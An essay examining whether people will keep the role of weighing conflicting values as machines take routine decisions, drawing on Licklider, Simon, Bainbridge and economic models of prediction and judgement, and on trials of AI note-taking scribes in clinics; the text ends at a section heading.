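# Human judgement between conflicting values when machines take the routine decisions

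## The argument and where it came from

Many decisions contain both a question of fact and a question of value, and a machine can answer the first while a person answers the second. When someone complains about a neighbour's loud music at night, a sound meter can measure the volume at the bedroom window, and a program can compare the reading with the legal limit and send a warning. No meter can determine what the limit should be, or whether a wedding party deserves an exception, because those questions set one person's enjoyment against another's sleep. Comparing the reading with the limit is a *routine decision*, which a stated rule or a model trained on past cases can settle without anyone weighing the values again. Setting the limit involves a *value trade-off*, a choice in which serving one value means giving up some of another.

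A common argument predicts that as machines take over routine decisions, people will turn to the rest. It has five steps:

1. Machines can take routine decisions, at least as well as people do.
2. Handing those decisions over frees human time and attention.
3. What remains is the interpretation of unclear cases and the choice between values that conflict.
4. People are good at settling such matters, or have a right to settle them whether or not they are good at it.
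5. So settling them becomes the human role.

Most public discussion concerns what machines can do, which is the easiest step to grant. The claim about time is more doubtful. An office that saves forty hours a week can use them for deliberation, but it can also cut staff or take on more cases, and the technology does not determine which. The *residual role*, the part of a decision left to people after the rest has gone to machines, may also turn out to be a mix of awkward tasks that involve few real value conflicts. The fourth step joins two claims that need different support. Observation could show that people weigh values badly, but not that they have no right to weigh them. A town council, for example, may set foolish noise limits and still be the proper body to set them. The conclusion also requires that people have the power to change the outcome, which the premises leave out. People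 with time, skill and a good claim to decide still have no role if the software's output takes effect before they can change it.

### Two versions from 1960

The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, predicted a close partnership in which people would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and evaluate the results, while computers did the "routinizable work" in between. His evidence was a record he kept of his own working hours in the spring and summer of 1957. He spent about 85 per cent of what he called his thinking time getting into a position to think, by finding information, plotting graphs or instructing an assistant how to plot. He once spent several hours making six sets of measurements of how well listeners understand speech against noise comparable with each other. He then needed only a few seconds to see the answer. He also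 found, to his embarrassment, that he had been choosing what to attempt largely by whether the clerical work was feasible.

Licklider's evidence is a sample of one, and he said he hoped he was not typical. It does support the claim about time, at least for a researcher who controls his own day. Caseworkers and court clerks do not control theirs, and a manager can fill the freed hours with more files. Licklider was also not thinking much about value conflicts, since the work he wanted to protect was scientific insight. He wrote only that people would set the goals "at least in the early years", and he thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the brain in most of its functions. He said the partnership might last ten years or five hundred.

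In the same year Herbert Simon, a political scientist and economist who helped to found the field of artificial intelligence, separated "programmed" from "nonprogrammed" decisions. Gorry and Morton (1971) quote his definitions in *A Framework for Management Information Systems*. A decision is programmed to the extent that it is repetitive and an organisation has worked out a definite procedure for it. It is nonprogrammed to the extent that it is novel, unstructured and consequential. Simon meant these as the ends of a continuum. Reordering stock is near the programmed end when a firm knows its costs, demand and delivery times. When the stock falls below a set level, a formula gives the quantity to order, and nobody has anything to choose. Klahr and Leavitt's mid-1960s paper, *Tasks, Organization Structures, and Computer Programs*, gives the decision to expand a factory as an example of the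 nonprogrammed end.

Simon gave three reasons why a decision might have no ready procedure: the problem has not come up before, its structure is elusive or complex, or it is important enough to deserve its own treatment. The first two reasons can disappear if someone studies the problem and writes a procedure. But an organisation might have a good formula for a grave decision and still want a person to take it. The modern argument relies heavily on the importance of the decision, though Simon did not.

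Simon expected computers to make the nonprogrammed decisions too. In 1958 he and his collaborator Allen Newell wrote that research was about to bring computers to bear on "the exercise of judgment and intuition" (reprinted by Klahr and Leavitt). In a second text of 1960, which Langlois (2002) discusses in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, Simon predicted that in much less than twenty-five years machines would be technically able to replace people in every function in an organisation. In August 1983 he still saw "no discernible limits" to what people could program computers to do, as he told the interviewer Betsy Staples (1983) in *Computer Intelligence*. His date was wrong by decades, but the direction of his prediction looks more accurate. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, describe how AI systems passed human expert scores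 between 2023 and 2026 on tests of graduate-level science, competition mathematics and software engineering.

Simon argued that people would still have a role because of comparative advantage, the economists' principle that work should go to whoever is *relatively* better at it. Suppose, in his example, that computers match executives in quality but are a hundred times faster at investment decisions and ten times faster at handling employees' grievances. An hour of computer time then replaces a hundred executive hours on investments but only ten on grievances. So the firm gives the investments to the computer and leaves the grievances to the executives, although the computer is faster at both.

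Grievances are full of conflicting claims, so Simon arrives at roughly the division of labour that follows from the five-step argument, without assuming that people have any special gift for such conflicts or any right to settle them. His reasoning holds only while machine time is scarce. Once a firm can run a second computer for less than an executive's salary, it has no economic reason to leave grievances to the executive. Langlois adds another reason for the human role: it pays to build narrow machines and surround them with flexible people. A professor, for instance, turns a messy exam essay into a letter grade that the registrar's office can process. This reason has weakened since companies began to sell general-purpose models, which can also read the essay.

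### Deciding, choosing and the claim of right

Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, rejected the whole approach in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He used "deciding" to mean computation, which a programmer can in principle write down, and "choosing" to mean the product of judgement, which he held was not calculation. He was willing to suppose that computers could produce judicial decisions or psychiatric assessments, and that some would be correct. But he argued that people should not give computers these tasks, because a computer would reach its results on grounds that no human being should accept.

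This kind of argument holds however much the machines improve, which is its main advantage over Simon's. But it does not explain how to tell deciding from choosing in a given office at a given time, and it does not guarantee that people who keep the choice will make it well.

In *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2025) gives a current version of the distinction between fact-based and judgement-based decisions. Whether a tumour is cancerous is a question of fact, so a patient should want the more accurate diagnosis, whether it comes from a person or a machine. For such questions, he expects even the partnership of person and machine to be temporary, as it was in chess. People played best until the 1990s, then a good player with a good computer could beat either alone, and now the computer plays best by itself. Immigration policy has no single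 right answer, and neither does a conflict between one person's right to play music and another's right to quiet. Schneier suggests that people might work out the rules, while machines apply them and send the hard cases back.

Keith Douglas, commenting under Schneier's essay, asked whether the line marks what people do better or only where they ought to be cautious. He also asked what should happen when someone claims that a system is better at some ethical matter. Schneier's examples suggest the reply that nobody can be better at answering a question that has no factual answer. But that reply also rules out the claim that people are good at such questions, so the only remaining reason for people to decide them is that they have the right to.

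Another reader, Colin, raised self-driving cars. Statistics might show that they kill fewer people overall, but a society could still find those deaths less acceptable than the ones it has now, so the statistics alone would not settle the decision. The tumour example also involves a value judgement, since someone has to decide how many false alarms are worth one cancer caught early. Most decisions therefore involve both facts and values, and dividing whole decisions between people and machines will leave many value trade-offs to the machines.

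### What designers leave behind

The best-known objection to the third step, about what remains, comes from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. Her paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983) examined the control of industrial plants, with examples from aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge observed that designers who regard the human operator as unreliable try to remove the operator, but then leave that same operator the tasks they could not think how to automate. The result can be "an arbitrary collection of tasks", to which the designers may have given little thought or support. Licklider had already noticed such systems in 1960 and suggested calling them "humanly extended machines". If Bainbridge is right, the remaining tasks will be those that were hard or expensive to program, and nothing guarantees that they will consist of interpretation and value conflict.

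Bainbridge also argued that people do the leftover tasks with less practice. An experienced operator brings a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while a novice makes it swing around the target. Physical skills decay with disuse, so an expert who has spent years watching an automatic system may have become a novice again. Knowledge fades too, since people recall best what they use often. Operators also need time to build up a picture of the present situation. In manual plants, they would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who takes over suddenly from a machine has no such picture, and the takeover usually comes when something has gone wrong and the job demands more skill than average. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need a person, may need the largest spending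 on training.

She also reviewed early experiments on whether automation frees people to think about other things. Pilots who flew with an autopilot reported planning in less depth when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, presumably because the autopilot was handling them. They reported more planning when the aircraft itself had an emergency, apparently because the autopilot left them free to think. In another study, a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well. These were small studies of a special kind of work, but they are evidence against assuming that automation always frees attention.

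The ability to weigh one person's claim against another's may not fade in the same way as the skills Bainbridge's operators needed, which were steady hands and a mental model of a plant. The worry is still serious if people learn what is at stake in hard cases by handling easy ones. An officer who has listened to neighbours' music in two hundred bedrooms knows something that an officer who reads only the disputed files does not. Uwe Friedrichsen, in *AI and the ironies of automation*, applies the point to staff who supervise AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. He argues that today's supervisors learned the trade by practising it and that their successors will not have had the chance.

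### Two kinds of work under one name

Writers on the subject use "judgement" for two activities that have little in common. One is deciding what outcomes are worth and how to weigh them against each other, as a councillor does when voting for a lower noise limit after eleven at night. The other is checking whether a machine's output is correct, as a technician does when they suspect that a noise meter has drifted. This second activity is better called *verification*.

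The distinction matters because progress in machines affects the two differently. Verification gets harder as the machine improves. Bainbridge pointed out that the owners installed the computer because it decides better than the operator, and they then ask the operator to confirm that it decides well. The computer works faster and takes more factors into account, so the operator cannot follow its rules in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. She called this "an impossible task". Boredom makes it harder still, because even highly motivated people cannot watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour, and there is little to see when a machine makes few errors. The likely result is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

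Judgement in the sense of weighing values does not suffer in this way. A more accurate sound meter does not make the council's vote redundant, and may make it more consequential, since the software will now enforce the limit exactly. The five-step argument is about judgement in this sense, but much of the evidence that people cite for it concerns verification. Margondai and colleagues, for example, argue that the human contribution should move from volume of work towards a combination of judgement, verification and oversight. They find that shift in experiments but barely at all in labour-market data, so even in its loosest form the conclusion is still more a hope than a trend.

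### Before, beside and after the machine

People can exercise judgement at three points, and an institution that wants to keep a human role has to pick at least one.

People can act *before* the machine by setting the rule it applies or the *weights* in its formula, which are the numbers that fix how much each consideration counts in a combined score. A council does this when it sets a noise limit. A single choice governs thousands of cases, so it deserves a great deal of deliberation, but few people take part in it and they must resolve conflicts they have not yet encountered.

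People can act *beside* the machine, as when an official sees its recommendation in each case and then decides whether to follow or *override* it. Most people picture this when they hear of a *human in the loop*, which means that a person must act, or can step in, before the output takes effect. Working this way keeps the person close to the facts, but it takes human time in every case, which is hard to reconcile with the promise that automation will free up time.

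People can also act *after* the machine decides, by handling exceptions and appeals from those who object to the result. The machine may also escalate cases that are unclear, contested or serious. They then spend time only on cases with a problem, but a person who never learns of the decision, or lacks the energy to fight it, gets no human attention.

In Schneier's proposal, people act before and after the machine decides, but not alongside it. Licklider similarly wanted scientists to choose the criteria in advance and deal with the rare situations that no program covered. Such a scheme depends heavily on how the machine picks the cases to send back, and somebody has to write that rule too. If the noise program escalates only complaints with readings close to the limit, no official will see the complaint about the wedding party, because its reading was far above the limit.

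## An economic model: machines predict, people judge

Economists have a reason to expect that automation will make human judgement more valuable. When a good becomes cheaper, demand grows for whatever is used with it, as cheaper printers increase demand for ink. In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) apply this reasoning to decisions. They treat recent AI as a fall in the cost of *prediction*, which they define as using available information to fill in missing information. A prediction in this sense can concern the present, such as whether a mass on a scan is malignant. By *judgement* they mean working out what each possible result would be worth.

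Their main example is a card payment. A bank will approve a payment it knows is legitimate and refuse one it knows is fraudulent. But if software estimates a 5 per cent chance of fraud, the bank has to know how much it loses by turning away an honest customer and how much by paying a thief. Agrawal and colleagues treat finding these values as work that takes time and that only people can do, whereas most decision theory takes them as given.

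### The set-up

The basic model has two possible states of the world, with probabilities μ and 1 − μ. The decision-maker chooses between two actions. The safe action yields S in either state. The risky action yields either a high payoff R or a low payoff r, where R > S > r, and nobody initially knows which payoff it yields in each state. For each state, the probability of the high payoff is v. Prediction reveals which state has occurred, while judgement reveals whether the risky action yields R or r in a given state.

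Two conditions keep the problem interesting. The first is

vR + (1 − v)r ≤ S

so a person who has done no judging plays safe, even if they know the state. The second is

max{μR + (1 − μ)r, μr + (1 − μ)R} ≤ S

so a person who has found that the risky action is good in one state and bad in the other also plays safe, unless they know which state they are in.

Judgement costs time. In each period of thought the person settles the payoff for one state with probability λ, and each period of delay shrinks the eventual payoff by a discount factor δ. The two combine into a single measure of how easy judgement is, λ̂ = λ / (1 − (1 − λ)δ), which is close to 0 when the question is nearly hopeless and 1 when the answer is immediate. A person with a prediction need think only about the state that has actually come about, and can expect

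max{λ̂[vR + (1 − v)S], S}

The second term is there because the person can always skip the thinking and play safe.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented and do not come from the paper. A council must choose between holding a summer concert in the town hall and holding it on the green. A concert in the hall is certain to be worth 2. On the green, the wind is equally likely to carry the sound over the old town or the new estate. A concert there is worth 5 if the sound goes one way and −3 if it goes the other, but the councillors have not yet worked out which neighbourhood could bear the noise. The wind forecast is the prediction, and weighing the two neighbourhoods' claims is the judgement.

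| What the council knows | Best choice | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Hall | 2 |
| Wind direction only | Hall | 2 |
| Which neighbourhood could bear the noise only | Hall | 2 |
| Both | Green if the wind is right, otherwise hall | 3.5 |

In each of the first three rows, the green offers an even chance of 5 or −3, an average of 1, so the council books the hall, which is worth 2. With both a forecast and judgement, it gets 5 half the time and 2 the other half, an average of 3.5. Either one is therefore worth up to 1.5 to a council that already has the other. The gain requires both, and the arithmetic doesn't determine whether the councillors or the forecasters get paid for it.

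Delay reduces the gain from talks. If each round has an even chance of settling the matter and each round of delay takes a tenth off the value, the payoff falls from 3.5 to about 3.2. If each round has only a one-in-ten chance, the payoff falls to about 1.8, and the council does better to book the hall at once without talks. In this model, it can therefore be sensible to leave hard questions of value unexamined.

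The example also shows that the model deals very little with conflict. The council adds up the sleep of two neighbourhoods on a single scale, and judgement consists of reading the total. Real councillors may disagree about the scale. Agrawal and colleagues note that their model has only one agent, so it can measure the value of knowing what matters but cannot represent two people who want different things.

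### When better prediction lowers the value of judgement

In the example, prediction and judgement are valuable only together because exactly one wind direction is favourable. In the paper, each state's payoff is independent of the other's, so the concert might be fine whichever way the wind blows. Judgement then has some value even without a forecast. With the same numbers, and if judgement takes no effort, it raises the expected payoff from 2 to 2.75, and a forecast adds the remaining 0.75.

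Whether prediction and judgement are complements or substitutes depends on how easy judgement is. With these numbers, a council whose ease of judgement λ̂ is below 4/7 never deliberates and gains nothing from a forecast. Between 4/7 and 6/7, a forecast becomes more valuable as judgement gets easier. Above 6/7, its value falls as judgement gets easier still, because the council can settle both neighbourhoods' cases in advance and has less need to know which one will arise. In summarising their result, Agrawal and colleagues say that prediction and judgement are complements as long as judgement is not too difficult, but their proof also sets an upper limit on how easy it can be.

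A companion paper, *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018), separates judgement that uncovers hidden opportunities from judgement that uncovers hidden costs. In this version, the decision-maker already knows roughly which state is good, but may or may not notice something that changes the payoff. Suppose the council knows that a west wind is the good state. An official might discover that a famous band is free that night, which would raise the good payoff from 5 to 9, or that pupils near the green have exams the next morning, which would cut it to 1.

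Without a forecast, the council plans to use the hall. News of the exams doesn't change that plan, but news of the band raises the average value of the green to 3 and moves the concert outdoors. With a forecast of west wind, the council already plans to use the green. News of the band then changes nothing, while news of the exams moves the concert back to the hall. Better prediction therefore makes spotting opportunities less valuable and spotting drawbacks more valuable. An official who is equally good at both may become less valuable overall. With these numbers, a perfect forecast halves such an official's value, because their warnings matter only when the wind is from the west, which happens half the time.

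If this is right, people who work with good predictions will mostly find reasons to hold back. That role is real, but narrower than the five-step argument implies.

### Many states, and people in the middle

Real decisions involve far more than two states. Suppose there are N states, ordered from most to least common, and the machine can identify the first m but cannot tell the others apart. When nobody can identify the state, judging is not worth the effort and the decision-maker chooses the safe action. As the machine improves, m rises, and people can use their judgement in more states.

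So far this favours the human role. But in the most common states somebody will have worked out the best action long ago, and a programmer can write it down, which turns these into what Simon called programmed decisions. If there are k such states, the expected payoff has three parts:

- states 1 to k, where the machine predicts and applies a coded judgement: μᵢ[vR + (1 − v)S] each
- states k + 1 to m, where the machine predicts and a person judges: λ̂μᵢ[vR + (1 − v)S] each
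- states m + 1 to N, where a default applies: μᵢS each

A default doesn't need a person either, since a machine can take the safe option as well as anyone. People are left with the middle group, cases common enough to predict but too rare for anyone to have written down the answer. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the most complex tasks may be more open to automation, because nobody knows how to do better than a rule of thumb. *Take the messy job* (Owens, 2026) describes a new book by three economists, who similarly predict that the messiest jobs are more likely to survive AI than the hardest ones.

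Better prediction therefore raises m, which gives people more to do, but it also lets an employer watch what they do in the new cases and code it, which raises k. An employer would want to do this because, in the formula, a coded state yields the full payoff, while a state that waits for a person yields only the fraction λ̂ of it. According to the authors, self-driving cars use coded judgement because once a car can predict what is around it, saying what it should do is fairly easy. A person's judgement still governs the car, but that person exercised it before the car set off.

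### Leaving decisions to the machine

People may also give up decisions that they could improve. Agrawal and colleagues model a person with formal authority over many kinds of case, whose judgement gets worse as they try to watch more of them. In the model, the best policy is to attend only to the cases above a cut-off, where judgement matters most, and let the machine's prediction settle the rest. The machine then has what the economists call real authority over the cases below the cut-off, although the person still has formal authority over them.

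Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an officer receives sixty files a day, each with a one in ten chance of containing a hidden problem. A missed problem causes a loss of 100 in twenty of the files and 10 in the other forty. If the officer reads only the twenty, they catch nine in ten of the problems there and prevent an average loss of 180 a day. If they read all sixty, they are rushed, catch half the problems and prevent an average loss of 120. They should leave the forty alone, even though their attention would improve the decision in any one of them.

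This differs from automation bias, since nobody here trusts the machine too much. It is also harder to correct, because training the officer to be more sceptical would make the result worse. The model gives no way to check whether 10 is the right figure. That figure measures how much an error harms the person who decides, and an error that is minor for an office may ruin the family named in the file. The model also implies that when high-stakes cases become more common (an increase in complexity), the officer concentrates on fewer kinds of case and leaves more to the machine.

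### Can a machine learn the judgement?

This economic model depends on the assumption that only people can judge. In 2019 the authors defended it by arguing that no AI could work out a person's values outside simple experiments. But each time a bank's staff block a payment that the software would have approved, the bank gains a record of their judgement. With enough of these examples, software can predict when staff would step in, and prediction then replaces their judgement.

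Agrawal and colleagues raised this objection themselves in 2018, and added that a firm could have its machine make more predictions just to provoke reactions it can learn from. They saw three obstacles: some events are too rare to supply enough examples, privacy makes some data unavailable, and workers who suspect they are training their replacement have a motive to sabotage the training. They also conceded that human judgement is often biased, although their model assumes it is always accurate.

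Prat (2019), in *Comment on "Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity"*, offers a stronger defence. A university can train a model on past students to predict an applicant's grades. But the university does not know how admitting people with high grades affects its ultimate goals, which include producing successful, ethical graduates who add to its reputation. Prat argues that more data of the same kind will not answer that question. This is persuasive about grades, but part of what the university lacks is knowledge of cause and effect, which a better study could supply. The university would still have to decide how much ethics should count against success.

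The 2018 obstacles also look lower now. They apply to a machine that has to learn each office's judgement from that office's own files, whereas language models have already absorbed a vast quantity of human evaluation from text. In an interview, Justified Posteriors' *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines*, Goldfarb said he had not anticipated how quickly language and coding would become prediction problems. He accepted that a machine with enough data can learn to predict judgement, but said people then "move up the stack" to higher-order judgements. He also said such prediction has limits, because there may never be enough data, tastes change, and nobody can observe what would have happened after a different choice. Andrey Fradkin, one of the hosts, objected that humans can't observe this either, and Goldfarb agreed.

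Goldfarb still maintained that machines built to serve people need people to know what they want. Somebody must also decide how to act on a prediction that is nearly always right, and whether to act differently when accuracy rises from 99.99 to 99.9999 per cent. These are good answers, but they don't settle how many people will be needed to make such judgements. Goldfarb described a man at a large healthcare organisation who used to build AI tools and now hears from twenty or more vendors a week, of which he chooses one or two. A buyer who picks a vendor, Goldfarb said, also hands over part of the decision about what matters, and he accepted that this could give a few developers extraordinary power. If human judgement shifts to choosing the tools, one buyer and a few companies may make judgements that hundreds of clinicians used to make.

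The objection weakens one half of the argument's fourth step more than the other. If people should judge because they are good at it, a machine that reliably predicts their judgement removes that reason. Their right to judge is unaffected, because even a perfect forecast of a council's vote is not a vote. In practice, replacing the vote with the forecast would also mean that councillors stopped making the fresh judgements that would reveal a change of mind.

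### The authors' later model

*The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) presents a newer model that divides judgement into two kinds. *Opportunity judgement* is noticing that something could be improved, and better tools always make it more valuable. *Payoff judgement* is knowing what to do with a result, and is closer to what the earlier papers call judgement. Better tools make payoff judgement more valuable only if people do not reduce their effort so much that their results get worse.

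The authors argue that full automation is at a disadvantage because someone must fix its judgement in advance. Suppose that a person spots the next improvement 80 per cent of the time, that each further round is worth a tenth less than the one before, and that an automated system is only nine-tenths as good as the person at each kind of judgement. The losses compound because a missed opportunity ends the process. If nothing else differs and running costs are zero, the system produces about 64 per cent as much value as the person. The authors infer that, paradoxically, full automation may become less attractive as tools improve, because the same tools make the person more productive.

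That inference assumes that the automated system stays the same while the person's tools improve. In practice, the same advance usually improves both. The model also excludes, by definition, a machine whose judgement is better than a person's. It explains well why a rigid system performs worse than a flexible person, but that comparison is less relevant now that general-purpose AI models can adapt to individual cases.

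Another model by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, *Genius on Demand* (2025), covers research and similar work on new questions. In it, the most able people work on the questions furthest from existing knowledge, where their advantage over AI is greatest, and AI may completely displace routine workers in the long run. In the 2019 model, people were in the middle ground instead, so the two models together don't settle where people will end up.

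### Has demand for judgement risen?

A higher return to judgement means that an extra hour of it is worth more, but not necessarily that employers want more hours or more people. There is little evidence on either point. Agrawal and colleagues found little empirical work that separates judgement from other skills. The closest evidence is an experiment by Roldán-Monés, who gave an AI tool to randomly chosen participants in a university debating competition. Weaker debaters became clearer, while stronger ones improved in credibility, rebuttal and the quality of their arguments. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the tool replaced skill in execution and made judgement more valuable. The results are consistent with this explanation, but the experiment did not measure judgement, and rebuttal is not obviously a matter of values.

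In call centres, however, automating prediction did not make judgement more valuable, because judgement was never scarce there. In a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, an AI assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 14 per cent on average and by 34 per cent among novice and low-skilled staff, but had little effect on experienced staff. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment*, explain that experienced staff had been better at predicting the best reply, which the software now did for everyone.

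The economist Jason Furman used to run the White House Council of Economic Advisers, which had a staff of about thirty-five. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of what it did. He separates this from the more important question of what such a council should do in future. His figure is an informed guess about one office, but it illustrates how judgement could become a larger share of the work while fewer people do that work.

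The supply of good judgement may also be shrinking. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) argues that firms are hiring fewer juniors because AI handles the routine work that used to train them. This extends Bainbridge's worry about lost practice to a whole profession. If so, the price of good judgement could rise even if demand for it does not.

*Judgement in the Age of Jev* (Hill, 2026) makes the most direct argument that demand for human judgement will grow. Jev is a model that the company TypeSafe AI sells for fast, cheap decisions such as scoring, routing and checking. Its name refers to the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed that using a resource more efficiently can increase its total consumption. Hill applies this idea to evaluation. A firm that once checked a tenth of its transactions might check them all, or test a proposal against twenty criteria instead of three. Some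 of these checks will reveal exceptions and clashes between criteria that nobody had noticed, and people may have to settle them.

The effect on human work depends on the rate of exceptions. Say a firm used to check 1,000 of its 10,000 transactions and sent 5 per cent of those, or 50, to a person. If it now checks all 10,000 and sends 2 per cent, people get 200 cases. If it sends 0.4 per cent, they get 40, fewer than before. Hill calls the rise in human work a deduction, not an established result, and expects no rebound where firms have little use for extra checks or where integration and review costs are high.

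People would also need to verify many of the new cases before judging them, and adding more machine evaluators helps less than it seems to. Hill cites a test by Kohli in which nine leading language models, acting as judges, provided only about as much information as two independent votes because they tended to make the same mistakes.

A growing number of contested cases also does not guarantee that people will decide them. Systems like Jev can act alone when their confidence is above a set threshold and send cases for review when it is below. Hill points out that whoever sets the threshold is allocating decision rights. A manager whose reviewers have fallen behind can lower it, which shrinks the queue without anyone judging the cases removed from it.

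## Clinics: time saved by AI note-taking and skill kept after delegation

Medical note-taking is a good test of the claim that delegation frees time for deliberation, because few physicians want to keep the task and hospital software already logs how long it takes. American physicians spend an average of 2.3 hours on documentation for every eight hours of patient care, according to Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*. Many hospitals now give part of this work to *ambient AI scribes*, programs that listen to a visit and draft the note. Physicians also have many value trade-offs to spend the saved time on. For example, a frail patient with an early cancer may have to weigh a longer life against months of unpleasant treatment, and a doctor with ten spare minutes could help them think it through.

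### How a scribe works

*Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan, Rafi and colleagues, 2026) describes Note Buddy, an AI scribe that Singapore General Hospital built for its own clinics. The clinician first sets up a template for the note. During the visit, speech recognition turns the conversation into text and identifies who is speaking, even if the speakers switch between languages. When the visit ends, a language model condenses the transcript into a draft note, usually within 10 to 30 seconds. The clinician reads the draft, corrects it where necessary and copies it into the patient's record.

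The clinician works alongside the AI scribe and has full control over the note, since nothing enters the record until they accept it. But they only have to verify the note, which involves little weighing of values. If scribes lead to more deliberation, it will have to happen in the time the scribes save.

### The randomised trials

Paul Lukac and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to use one of two commercial AI scribes, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to join a control group that wrote notes as usual. The results appeared in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025). Over two months, physicians using Nabla cut their average time per note from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds. But the control group also became 18 seconds faster, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI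 scribes may reduce documentation time*. Nabla therefore saved about 23 seconds per note beyond the control group's improvement, or less than eight minutes over twenty visits. The trial found no clear time saving from DAX Copilot.

These averages include visits in which physicians did not use the scribe. They used DAX in about a third of visits and Nabla in slightly fewer. If the whole gain came from visits with a scribe, Nabla saved a little over a minute in each.

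Both groups with scribes reported less burnout than the control group, by about 7 per cent on the main scale. Physicians with DAX improved at least as much as those with Nabla, although DAX saved them no measurable time. The relief may therefore come from something other than saved time, such as not having to type and listen at once. Expectation may also have contributed, because the physicians knew whether they had a scribe. The researchers recruited them through department emails and referrals from leaders, according to an earlier version of the paper, *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*.

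*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, a talk by investigators Afshar and Baumann (2026), describes the second trial, which took place at the University of Wisconsin's health system. All 66 clinicians received a scribe called Abridge, but they were randomly assigned to start using it in week 1, 7 or 13 of the 24-week trial. Those still waiting served as the comparison group. According to a summary by Rethinking Clinical Trials, clinicians saved an average of 21 minutes on notes and 30 minutes on work outside working hours.

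The second figure, the time saved after hours, depends on some extreme values that arose when Afshar and Baumann converted the computer logs to a standard eight-hour day. Without the top 3 per cent of observations, this saving shrinks to about 11 minutes and is no longer statistically significant. The time saved on notes hardly changes when they exclude its outliers.

The effect on burnout was larger than at UCLA. The Wisconsin clinicians' burnout score fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale, according to *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review that includes the trial. With the scribe, 35 per cent of clinicians had high work exhaustion, compared with 56 per cent without it. Professional fulfilment rose slightly, but not enough to meet the trial's threshold for significance.

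In a third randomised trial, Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues (2026) had 160 outpatient clinicians each try two AI scribes in turn. This design compares the two products but does not isolate the effect of using a scribe. The review *Artificial intelligence-driven work systems and employee burnout* reports that burnout fell from its starting level with both.

None of these trials measured deliberation, so we can't tell from their results how much of the saved time clinicians spent thinking about difficult cases. The Wisconsin researchers measured the most outcomes, twelve, including well-being, time in notes, after-hours work, how soon clinicians finished each note, whether patients came back within two weeks, task load, effects on personal relationships, control over the schedule and trust in AI.

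### Where the minutes went

Rotenstein and colleagues conducted the largest study of what clinicians did after adopting an AI scribe. They studied 8,581 clinicians at five American academic health systems, comparing changes among the 1,809 who received a scribe with changes among those who did not. For every eight hours of scheduled appointments, adopters spent 16 minutes less on notes but only 13 minutes less on the electronic record as a whole. The researchers suggest that clinicians may have spent the difference on other tasks, such as answering patients' messages or checking earlier notes. Adopters also saw about one extra patient every two weeks, although none of the five systems required them to take more. Their after-hours work did not change significantly.

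At these rates, a clinician with twenty hours of appointments a week saves about 34 minutes of work on the record. If an appointment takes half an hour, the additional visits take up about 15 of those minutes, which leaves 19 unexplained. The clinician might have spent them on patients, lunch or a hard case. Rotenstein and colleagues say they did not assess where the time went. Most adopters had chosen to have a scribe, so they may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

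In Singapore, Tan and colleagues had observers in the consulting room watch nine clinicians during 169 consultations, in one clinic session with an AI scribe and one without. With the scribe, time at the computer fell from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes per patient, but consultation length and total time per patient did not change significantly. Clinicians looked at the patient for 77 per cent of the consultation with the scribe and 70 per cent without it. Tan and colleagues conclude that the scribe shifted effort towards patients but did not speed up the clinic.

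This is encouraging, but the gain is small. Consultations with the scribe were slightly shorter on average, so the higher percentage amounts to less than half a minute of extra eye contact. The clinicians were experienced users of the scribe and chose the sessions themselves. An observer also can't learn much from eye contact about whether doctor and patient are weighing anything up.

In interviews from the Wisconsin trial, patients described clinicians who asked more open-ended questions, explained things more clearly and went beyond the complaint that had prompted the visit. A doctor who asks open questions is more likely to learn that a patient dreads losing their driving licence more than having another fall. But only 20 of the 856 patients invited took part, and those who volunteer may be unusually pleased with their care. Ten clinicians also said in interviews that they focused more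 on the patient.

Some of the gain went to the institutions. Afshar and Baumann report that the Wisconsin health system cut the number of clinicians using remote human scribes from 250 to 35, saving $4.4 million, and has built a $2 million reduction into its budget. *Ambient documentation appears to reduce clinician workload* (I.M. Matters, 2025) reports that Massachusetts clinicians who used both AI and a human scribe had less after-hours work and better financial productivity within 50 days. At Rotenstein's five centres, the extra revenue was only about $167 per clinician per month.

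Whether an AI scribe saves a clinician time depends on what it replaces, and a clinician who loses a human scribe may end up with less time. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a pilot in one emergency department where physicians spent 4.3 minutes in an adult patient's notes with an AI scribe and 1.8 minutes with a human one.

The total time saved also doesn't show when that time becomes available. Saving twenty-three seconds after each of twenty visits does not make room for an eight-minute conversation with the one patient who needs it, unless somebody changes the appointment schedule. The savings may also come in visits where extra time is less needed. In another emergency department that the review covers, physicians used the scribe in only 11 per cent of eligible visits, and mostly in less serious cases that did not need an interpreter. A hospital that wanted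 more deliberation could set aside a longer appointment each afternoon for a difficult decision, but in these studies clinicians used the software with their timetables unchanged.

### From writing to checking

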